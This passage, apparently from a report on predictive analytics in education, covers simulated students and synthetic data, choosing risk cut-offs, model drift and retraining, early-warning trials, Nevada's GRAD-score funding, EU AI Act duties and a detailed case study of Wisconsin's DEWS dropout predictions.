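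Many developers skip such tests. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cites a review of research from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies gave no evidence that their simulated learners were valid. This matters because a simulation can easily favour the software under test. If developers use Bayesian knowledge tracing both to simulate students and to estimate their mastery, the estimates will look excellent because the simulated students fit all of the model's assumptions. Real students may not fit them, because they may guess more often, forget what they learned or ask a chatbot.

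One demanding test compares the learning curves of simulated students, which show how errors decline with practice, with those of real students. *TutorGym* (2025) reports that several older simulated learners, which acquire skills from examples and feedback, reproduced real students' curves without being fitted to student data. When it was published, no one had directly compared these older learners with ones based on language models on this test.

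Language models can produce fluent conversation, but they can usually handle material that the simulated student is supposed to find difficult, a problem researchers call the competence paradox. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses transcripts of teachers practising with simulated young learners to examine how this competence appears in the simulations. If a simulated child corrects a mistake after one vague hint, a trainee teacher may wrongly conclude that the hint was a good explanation.

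In a 2025 study summarised in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, expert teachers talked to simulated students and identified signs of realism, including the kinds of errors the students made, whether their knowledge developed consistently, what questions they asked, and how they used language. The teachers' judgements also revealed weaknesses in current simulations. Another 2025 study used a language model to judge whether students were real. This is cheaper, but it is unclear whether a language model can do it as well as people.

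*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares a simulated student's reply at a given point in a conversation with what the real student said there. This avoids relying on general impressions, but a simulated reply can differ from the real one and still be plausible.

Technical tests alone are not enough. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of systems that simulate students, lists one that its developers had checked technically but never formally evaluated for education. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) states that giving a language model a more detailed student profile doesn't by itself make the simulation faithful, and that a simulation valid for one use may not be valid for another.

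A developer can use almost any simulated learner to find crashes and dead ends in tutoring software. Before using one to choose between two versions of the software, the developer should check that the simulation would have correctly predicted which versions worked better in past experiments with real students. Even then, the developer needs a trial with real students before relying on the result.

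### A release checklist

Before releasing synthetic student data, a college should:

1. **State the purpose.** Name the analyses that the data should support and the decisions that nobody should base on them.
2. **Set aside real students first.** Keep them out of the generator, so that they can serve as a fair test of both utility and memorisation.
3. **Set one privacy budget.** Make it cover every column and every release about the same students, including results from checks on real data. Publish ε and δ.
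4. **Compare more than averages.** Check relationships between columns and, if the data cover a whole term, changes from week to week.
5. **Repeat the main analysis on real records.** Compare the size of each result as well as its direction.
6. **Test for exposure.** Search for copied records, simulate an attacker, and look closely at students with unusual combinations of details.
7. **Report on small groups separately.** List any group that the generator has lost or distorted, and give the number of real students behind each result.
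8. **Label every file as synthetic.** Include the date and the method, so that nobody mixes the records with real ones or uses them to generate more.
9. **Offer a way to check findings.** Name a trained person who will review requests and run approved programs on the real data. If the college can't provide this, it should release the data only for teaching and for testing software.

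## Keeping a system reliable once it is in use

Tests on past records show how a system would have performed before anyone acted on its flags. Once a college uses the system, advisers have limited time to act on those flags, students and courses change, and any help that works changes students' results. The college therefore has to keep checking the system for as long as it runs.

### Matching the cut-off to the help available

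Suppose that 200 of a college's 1,000 first-year students will fail without extra help. Four advisers can each meet 10 students a week, and the college wants to meet every flagged student within two weeks, so it can flag at most 80. The table shows three possible cut-offs for a well-calibrated model.

| Cut-off | Students flagged | Would fail | Precision | Recall | Time to meet them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
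| 35% risk | 250 | 150 | 60% | 75% | Just over 6 weeks |
| 55% risk | 120 | 90 | 75% | 45% | 3 weeks |
| 70% risk | 80 | 64 | 80% | 32% | 2 weeks |

The lowest cut-off has the highest recall, but it flags 250 students and the advisers can meet only 80. If they work through the names in alphabetical order, they will meet about 48 students who would fail, compared with 64 at the highest cut-off. The other 170 students could get something that takes little staff time, such as an email with a link for booking a meeting.

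A fifth adviser would add 20 places, which would go to students with a risk between 55% and 70%. In the table, 26 of the 40 students in that range would fail, so the new adviser would meet about 13 of those 26.

Flagging the same number of students every year keeps the workload steady but hides changes in how many need help. If a college flags 80 students a year, the list would still have 80 names even if twice as many students were in difficulty next year. A college that works this way should also count the students above a fixed level of risk.

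### What advisers need to see and record

The message "About 8 in 10 past students with similar scores failed" is clearer than a red light next to a student's name because it shows advisers how often such flags are wrong, in this case about two times in 10. The screen should also show the date of the latest data and any gaps, such as a missing deadline extension. Staff training can use past cases, including a false alarm and a student the system missed, so that advisers practise asking how a student is getting on before they assume something is wrong.

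For each flag, the college should record the score, the date, the model version, whether anyone contacted the student, what help they offered and whether the student accepted it. It needs the same record of help for students who weren't flagged. Otherwise it can't tell a wrong prediction from one that would have come true without the help.

The other checks follow the academic year.

| When | What to check | What it can reveal |
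|---|---|---|
| Every week | The number of records from each source | A broken data feed |
| On the prediction date | The inputs and the share of each group flagged, compared with last year | A new intake or a changed course |
| When results arrive | Precision, recall and calibration for each group, with confidence intervals | An outdated model or a new bias |
| Every year | The model against a simple rule, and the share of flags that led to help | A system that is no longer worth its cost |

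### How drift affects accuracy

*Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* distinguishes three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but students with the same inputs still get the same results. In label shift, the share of students who fail changes, but the data on failing students look the same as before. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different results than before.

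Suppose 10% of full-time students and 30% of part-time students fail, and a model predicts both rates correctly. If the share of part-time students rises from 20% to 50%, the overall failure rate rises from 14% to 20%. This change in the mix of students is called covariate shift. The model's predictions are still correct for both groups, so the college needs more advisers rather than a new model. If the college then cancels its evening tutorials and the failure rate among part-time students rises to 45%, the change is called concept drift. The model still predicts 30% for them, so it will miss students who need help.

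The pandemic caused several kinds of drift at once. When teaching moved online in 2020, students clicked more even if they studied no more than before. Many universities also relaxed their grading rules, so the same work could earn a better result. Training a model on records from that year can make its predictions for later students less accurate, just as records from 2019 were a poor guide to 2020. A single course can change just as abruptly. If a lecturer replaces ten quizzes with two, a model that treats few submissions as a warning sign may flag almost the whole class.

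A college can detect changed inputs immediately, but it usually can't confirm concept drift (a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes) until students' results arrive. After a major change, it may be safer to suspend the model and use teachers' referrals for a term.

Drift can also make a fair model unfair. In *When the Past != The Future*, Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias of models trained on student data grew in proportion to drift in that data, and that changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in the outcome. But in *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho et al. (2025) compared methods for reducing bias and found no correlation between the size or direction of drift and the resulting unfairness. Both papers found that a model that was fair at first may not stay fair, but they disagree about whether the amount of drift predicts the amount of bias. A college therefore can't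 use a drift score instead of counting errors in each group.

### When to retrain

If a model still ranks students well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the college can adjust them to match recent results. It should consider retraining if the ranking has worsened or the errors for any group have grown by more than chance would explain. The new model should replace the old one only if it does better on a recent cohort that neither was trained on, and the comparison should cover each group.

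In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding older cohorts to the training data. They warn that this may improve neither accuracy nor fairness if students or courses have changed. A college can train one version on the last two cohorts and another on the last five, then compare them. It can also train a version without the 2020 data.

Newer types of model don't always stay accurate for longer. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* cites a study by Levin and colleagues on software that detects when students game the system. In that study, recent detectors handled later data less well than older detectors built from simple decision trees.

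### When successful help makes the model look wrong

A successful support programme can make an accurate model appear inaccurate, because it prevents failures that the model correctly predicted. In the capacity example, 64 of the 80 flagged students would fail without help, so the model's precision is 80%. If advisers prevent half of those failures, only 32 of the 80 students fail, and the model's precision appears to be 40%. It would have stayed at 80% if the help had achieved nothing.

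Retraining on these results makes the problem worse, because past help distorts the labels. Students like these 80 now appear to have a 40% risk of failing, which is lower than the 46% for students who had an original risk between 35% and 55% and got no help. The next list of 80 would therefore leave out the kind of student who needs help most.

One way to predict how students would do without help is to train the model only on students from before the programme began, but their results become less relevant every year. Another is to include the help that each student received in the model and then predict the student's risk without it. This works only if the records are complete and include the reasons some students got help and others didn't. If advisers gave the most time to the students with the worst problems, and those problems weren't recorded, the model could make meeting an adviser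 look like a cause of failure.

The most reliable remedy is a lottery. The college could take the 120 students with a risk of at least 55% and draw 80 of them at random for its 80 places. The results of the other 40, who could still ask for help, would show what happens without an adviser's call. A small drawback is that the college would reach about 60 students who would otherwise fail, instead of 64. With groups of 80 and 40, the estimated effect has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so the college may need several years of results to detect a modest benefit. A college that has places for everyone at high risk can't justify withholding help, but it can randomly vary the kind of help it offers.

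### Do early warnings help students?

In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to start using an early warning system in 2014/15 or to wait a year. The system, EWIMS, combines simple warning signs, such as missing at least 10% of class time, with a seven-step process for reviewing the data and choosing how to help students. The trial included 37,671 students in their first or second year.

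| Share of students | Schools with EWIMS | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The falls in absence and course failure are large enough to matter to a school. When the researchers compared average grades instead of counting students below 2.0, they also found a significant difference (2.98 against 2.87). But the share of students behind on credits didn't change, and one year was too short to measure graduation.

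It is also unclear how the system helped. Nearly every school had trouble carrying out the seven steps. Schools with EWIMS did not review data more often than the others or offer more kinds of help, although they were more likely to have a team responsible for students at risk. These teams may have produced the benefit, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the warnings.

These results may not apply to a model that predicts dropout from hundreds of inputs, because the trial tested a whole school routine built on simple signs. Wisconsin's statewide system uses such a model, and an estimate of its effect on graduation is consistent with no effect. In universities, the help students receive may matter as much as the prediction. In the New York trial, for instance, financial aid reminders did the least for the students who were least likely to apply.

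### Nevada's use of a risk score to fund schools

Nevada uses a machine-learning risk score in its school funding formula, and was the first American state to do so, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). Infinite Campus, a vendor of school records software, calculates this "GRAD score" from about 70 details of a student's grades, attendance, behaviour and circumstances. The score runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means a high risk of not graduating on time. Education Week (2024) reports that the score can change daily, and that districts in several other states use it to find individual students who need attention.

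Nevada used to give extra money for every student eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. Its law now defines at-risk students as the fifth of students who most need help to graduate, and the state uses the GRAD score to find them. At-risk students who are also English learners or receive special education are funded through those programmes instead. The Nevada Department of Education gives these figures for the two methods.

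| | School lunches, fiscal year 2022 | GRAD score, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students counted | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The number of students fell by 74% while the total more than tripled. Most of the fall came from the decision to fund only a fifth of students, so any other measure with the same limit would also have excluded many children from poor families. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* objects to the move away from poverty-based funding and argues that the score is neither transparent nor better targeted.

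Some evidence suggests that the score finds students who need help. Tanner and colleagues found that 60% of at-risk students were at the lowest level in English tests, compared with 26% of other students. The score put 46% of Black students in the at-risk group, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 9% of white and 4% of Asian students. But the study assumed that the score predicts graduation accurately, and these percentages don't show whether it is equally accurate for each group.

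The list of students who qualify for funding also changes quickly. Between 2022/23 and 2023/24, the statewide total fell by less than 4%, but 47% of the students on the first list were not on the second. Score changes accounted for 27 of those 47 percentage points, and most of the other students had left the state's public schools. Because the state sets budgets from the previous October's count, schools receive money for many students who no longer qualify. In Washoe County, the number of funded students fell by 1,833 (36%) in one year, a difference worth about $6 million at the 2025 rate of $3,294 per student. Under a simpler measure, based on whether a family receives certain public benefits, the number would have fallen by only 7%.

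Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* calls one cause of these changes "punishing success", meaning that students who improve with the extra help lose the money that paid for it. This is another example of the feedback problem, though the figures don't show how many students improved because of the help. Some scores will have changed by chance, and because the cut-off is a rank, a student can also lose eligibility when other students' scores fall.

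Nevada has been reconsidering the score since 2025, when a new law, SB 460, ordered a review. A subcommittee of the State Board of Education asked for models of an "at-risk" definition based on low income and test results (Nevada Department of Education, *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting*, 2025). The state's school funding commission asked for ways to smooth yearly swings and for a simpler index that the public could inspect. Its members also discussed the legal and ethical problems of including gender in a proprietary algorithm (Nevada Department of Education, *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes Summary*, 2025). In February 2026, a working group was still meeting ahead of a 27 March deadline (Nevada Department of Education, 2026).

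### What to demand from a vendor

Nevada's commissioners were debating a formula that they couldn't inspect, years after the state had adopted it. A buyer has more power before signing. Besides the audits and the right to retraining that McConvey and colleagues recommended after their Ontario study, a contract should require:

1. A written statement of what the model predicts and which decisions it is suitable for.
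2. A list of the inputs, including any protected attributes.
3. A trial on one of the buyer's past cohorts.
4. A copy of every score, with its date and the version of the model, that the buyer can keep and audit.
5. Notice before the model changes, with the old and new scores for the same students.
6. Control over the cut-off, and a place to record what staff did about each flag.

A vendor may refuse to reveal how its product weighs the inputs because that is a trade secret. The buyer can still measure accuracy and bias if it has past scores and the students' results. If the vendor won't supply those scores either, the buyer can't check the product and shouldn't buy it.

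### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems used to decide admission or assign students to programmes, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education suits a student, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this list.

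| Use | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is admitted or qualifies for a scholarship | Yes |
| Placing students in a beginner or advanced course | Yes |
| Marking work that counts towards a final grade | Yes |
| Giving teachers information about students' engagement and progress | No |
| Adjusting the difficulty of exercises in a tutoring program | No |

An early warning system that only prompts a tutor to contact a student therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, though the draft's education examples don't include dropout prediction. The same risk score could become high-risk if a college used it to award scholarships or choose students for remedial courses, even if a person made the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor or preparatory tasks within a listed use, but not if they profile individuals, as a model that predicts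 each student's results generally does.

The guidelines are only a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they will not be binding even once final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its training. The Act sets no minimum AUC or largest acceptable gap between groups, so a college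 has to choose its own limits.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Leaseurope reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the kind that colleges use. Public institutions may have longer for some systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the delay was still a proposal, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities.

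The Act already bans most systems that infer students' emotions, so a college in the EU should take legal advice before using software that detects boredom or frustration. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, such as withdrawing a scholarship because of a risk score.

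## Wisconsin's dropout predictions as a worked case

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored the state's middle-school students for more than a decade. Researchers and journalists who have examined it seem to contradict each other on how accurate it was and which racial groups it disadvantaged, mostly because the two sides used different measures.

### How the system worked

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the department had asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. It turned to predicting dropouts after the governor cut that money from the budget.

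DEWS predicted whether a student would graduate within four years of entering high school. It therefore counted late graduates as failures along with dropouts, as the department intended (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*). Students in grades 6 to 9, aged roughly 11 to 15, received a score based on the previous year's records. High school counsellors, the main users, consulted the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

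*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 inputs to the dropout predictions. Some are the usual warning signs, such as absences, test scores, suspensions and changes of school. Others are race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunches. A third set describes the student's year group, including its average test scores and the share of students who were not white. The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and lunch status were inputs.

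The department trained new models every year, using the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. Those results arrive late, so it trained the 2020/21 eighth-grade model on students who were in eighth grade from 2011/12 to 2015/16. Another weakness of that year's predictions was their reliance on old test scores, because schools had closed in spring 2020 before the state tests. An eighth-grader's prediction depended on tests from sixth grade.

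A DEWS score is the estimated chance of graduating on time, so a low score means a high risk. The system added a margin of error, about 0.03 either way for most students, and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 0.785. A student with a score of 0.74 had a range of 0.71 to 0.77, entirely below the cut-off, so the system labelled that student high risk. A score of 0.77 meant moderate risk because its range included the cut-off, and a score of 0.83 meant low risk because its range was entirely above it. Each year the system labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk.

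### Accuracy in a grade of 65,000 students

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with their graduation records. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that Jared Knowles, who built the system, had estimated in *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015). Part of the drop probably comes from applying patterns from earlier students to later ones. When Perdomo and colleagues trained a new model on the same inputs and tested it on students from the training cohorts, the AUC was 0.86.

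Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade. Rounding the rates to whole percentages gives these approximate numbers for one grade.

| Label | Students | Graduate on time | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 7,150 | 5,000 | 2,150 |
| Moderate risk | 3,900 | 3,240 | 660 |
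| Low risk | 53,950 | 52,330 | 1,620 |
| Total | 65,000 | 60,570 | 4,430 |

If only the high-risk label counts as a flag, precision is 30%, recall is just under 50% and the false alarm rate is 8%. More than a third of the students who didn't graduate on time had a low-risk label. *Developing a Statewide Early Warning System* (Knowles, 2013) reported that early versions identified more than 60% of the students who would not graduate on time by the end of seventh grade. In the table, recall reaches that level (63%) only if moderate risk also counts as a flag.

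The true recall may be lower still. The table implies that 93% of students graduate on time, but the state's rate was about 90%. Students missing from the data are a likely reason, because the study's four cohorts average only about 54,000 students each. The department gave no score to students with too little data from the previous year, and many of them had probably moved or missed a lot of school.

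The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. This is close to Perdomo and colleagues' finding that just under 70% of students labeled high-risk graduate, since each of those graduates was a false alarm. Counting moderate-risk labels as flags too raises the share of false alarms to 75%, which may explain the small difference.

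The figure is false when applied to all DEWS predictions. The introduction to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an interview with two Wisconsin students, makes this mistake by describing the predictions in general as wrong nearly three quarters of the time. In the table, predictions are correct for 89% of students if high risk means "won't graduate" and the other labels mean "will", but a system that flagged nobody would be correct for about 93%.

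It is also debatable whether a high-risk label is "wrong" when the student graduates. Students received the label if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75%, so most of those just under that level should graduate even if every score is correct. Todd Feathers, who led The Markup's investigation, explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that the designers accepted more false alarms to catch more dropouts. High-risk students were still about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to graduate on time, so the label is useful for deciding whose situation to look at first.

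The scores were more misleading than the labels. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools in *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* that a student with a score of 60 out of 100 resembled past students who had graduated on time 60% of the time. Students actually graduated considerably more often than their scores implied. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign because the ranking was sound: students with higher scores did graduate more often. The error is benign for a counsellor who only ranks students, but a counsellor who believed the department's explanation would have badly overestimated students' risk of not graduating on time.

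### How both findings about race can be true

The Markup reported that DEWS raised more false alarms about Black and Hispanic students than about white students. Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were better calibrated for non-white students, but that white students would get help first.

Among students whose true chance of graduating on time was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Both scores were too low, but those of non-white students were more accurate. A school that starts with the lowest scores will reach the white students first, although both groups have the same risk. Both scores fall in the high-risk range, so the order matters when a school can't help every student labelled high-risk. Similarly, a non-white student just above the cut-off could be at greater risk than a white student just below it.

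The Markup's finding is compatible with this because graduation rates differ between groups. In 2022, 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students. As with the course model in Virginia, a group with more low scores can have more false alarms even when the scores understate its risk relative to white students.

The most quoted figures are false alarm rates 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The Markup published them in April 2023 in its main article, *False Alarm*, but they come from an internal analysis that the department carried out in 2021. That analysis is the basis for The Markup's statement that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

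It is less clear what the figures measure. The Markup described the system as wrong more often when it predicted that Black and Hispanic students wouldn't graduate, which suggests the figures are the share of flags that were false alarms. That is hard to reconcile with the later study, in which white students with a score of 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, and those with higher scores more often. Unless most high-risk white students had very low scores, the large majority of their flags were false alarms, and a share 42 points higher would exceed 100%.

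The figures make more sense as shares of the students who graduated. About 9% of Wisconsin's public school students are Black, which would be 5,850 students in a grade of 65,000, and about 4,150 of them would graduate on time. If the system had flagged at least 42% of those graduates, at least 1,740 of the 5,000 false alarms in the table would be for Black students, which is a plausible number.

Perdomo and colleagues compared white students with everyone else, so their results can't show whether the scores' accuracy differed among Black, Hispanic and Asian students. The results do suggest that the department could have fixed the problem, because the researchers' new models were well calibrated for non-white students, low-income students and students with disabilities, at least in the cohorts used for training. DEWS already used race as an input, but its scores were still less accurate for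 some groups than others.

### Whether the high-risk label helped

Comparing the graduation rates of high-risk and other students can't show whether the label helped, because the high-risk students were less likely to graduate in the first place. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just either side of a cut-off. Suppose two students score 0.784 and 0.786 after the system adds the margin of error. They are almost equally likely to graduate, but the system labels the first high risk and the second moderate risk. If the high-risk label brings extra help and the help works, students just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

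The researchers studied the 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label appeared to add 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

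This method fails if the students on either side of the cutoff differ in some other way. The researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move students across it, and students on both sides had similar attendance, family incomes and racial backgrounds. The estimate did change with the range of scores included, from 5.7 points with half the original range to 2.4 points with double, and both intervals included 0.

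The study couldn't establish whether DEWS affects graduation rates, because the sample near the cut-off was too small. An effect of 0 fits the data, but so does an effect of 10 points, which would be a great success for a school programme. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study with this much uncertainty would find a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. The Markup was therefore wrong to summarise the study as finding that DEWS "has had no effect on graduation rates". García Mathewson was more accurate a few months later in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writing that the researchers couldn't rule out an increase of 0.

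If the 4.8-point estimate held for all 7,150 high-risk students in a grade, about 340 more would graduate each year, with an interval from 140 fewer to 830 more. This is a rough guide because the estimate describes students near the cut-off, and those with much lower scores may respond differently. But it suggests that successful help was not the main reason for the false alarms, since even 830 extra graduates would be only a sixth of the 5,000 high-risk students who graduated.

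The design also compares one label with another, rather than DEWS with no system. A counsellor who ignores the labels and works upwards from the lowest score will treat students at 0.784 and 0.786 alike, so any benefit would produce no jump at the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues tried to detect these wider effects by checking whether DEWS's predictions contained information about graduation beyond its inputs. They found none, but this test requires the predictions to vary almost randomly from year to year, which they could not confirm.

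If the label did help, nobody knows how, because *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there was no systematic record of how schools responded to the scores. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) had already reported that the link between predictions and help was weaker than it could be, and that the state could do little to make schools act.

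About two thirds of districts logged in each year between 2018 and 2021, but that doesn't mean students got help. In The Markup's informal survey, 38% of the 80 districts that replied used the predictions. The department published a guide and ran training sessions, yet one superintendent recalled, "They just handed us the data." Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that sent disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, which does more harm to a wrongly flagged student than tutoring would.

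### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. The other also used each student's own records. The table describes the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model.

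| | School and district data only | With individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 68% | 61% |
| Attendance rate | 91% | 88% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Male | 52.5% | 63% |

The researchers argue that using the more accurate list would produce no more graduates than using the other one. If help adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, unless that chance is already close to 100%, then nearly everyone on either list has room to gain the full 5 points. Helping 7,150 students from either list would therefore produce about 360 extra graduates.

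This depends on every student gaining the same number of points. If help instead prevented one failure in eight, the individual list would produce 350 extra graduates, because about 2,790 of its students would otherwise fail. The school list, where 2,290 would otherwise fail, would produce 290, nearly a fifth fewer. But the school list could also produce more graduates than the individual list, because its students have better attendance and test scores and may be easier to help. In the New York trial of financial aid reminders, students with a moderate chance of applying gained more than those with the lowest chance. The discontinuity study measured the effect at only one level of risk, so it can't show how the effect varies with risk.

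The comparison may also overstate how well the school model would work in use. The researchers seem to have split students at random, so classmates from the same year could be in both the training and test sets. If a year group can be identified by its size and average marks, the model can learn how many of its members graduated, which no one would know when making a real prediction. Even with this possible advantage, the school model's AUC was about 0.08 lower than that of the model with individual records, a bigger gap than the one between the simplest and most complex methods in the Virginia study.

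Using school data alone would miss struggling students in successful schools. The individual model gave one in ten students in the test set less than a 90% chance of graduating even though they were not on the school list. In return, the state would need much less personal data and could pay for measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma.

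School data work well in Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated by income and race, and students at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Suppose two schools have 100 students each, and 20 of the 200 will drop out. School data show where to send help if 18 of the 20 attend one school, but if each school has 10, only individual records can help find them. Perdomo and colleagues think their findings may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota and Illinois, but warn against applying them to very different places, such as New York City.

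Some civil rights lawyers also prefer school data. Under American law, a government that treats people differently by race must show that doing so is "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout is such an interest, but lawyers told García Mathewson that a stigmatising label with no proven benefit could violate students' rights. Using school data would not remove race from the predictions entirely, because the researchers' school model still used the racial make-up of each year group and district.

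### The state's reply and the system since 2023

Abigail Swetz, a spokesperson for the department, denied that DEWS was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she told The Markup, adding that the department needed such tools because the education system was itself racist. She told PBS Wisconsin that she shared the concern about labelling students, but that the labels were meant to give them access to help. This is a fair defence of the system's purpose, but it doesn't address the evidence that white students would be helped before non-white students with the same risk, and the state had no records showing that the labels led to help.

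Students had not been part of the discussion. Maurice Newton, one of the two Black students The Markup interviewed, was shocked to learn that the state used race to predict graduation. He said the words "high risk" would not motivate anyone to graduate.

In October 2023, six months after the investigation appeared, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction wrote to districts that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system for college and career readiness. It removed the data from school dashboards on 12 October. In the letter, the department said it was exploring tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and did not mention bias or accuracy. On its website in August 2026, the department still described the data as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation.

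The department has told districts to use local data in the meantime, but local methods need the same checks DEWS did. Clune and Knowles noted that schools' own lists of at-risk students did not always match the system's, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which list was better.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024/25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009/10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of these students started high school in 2021, when DEWS was still running, so the record rate doesn't show that schools can do without it. The first class to start high school after the state withdrew the system is due to graduate in 2028.
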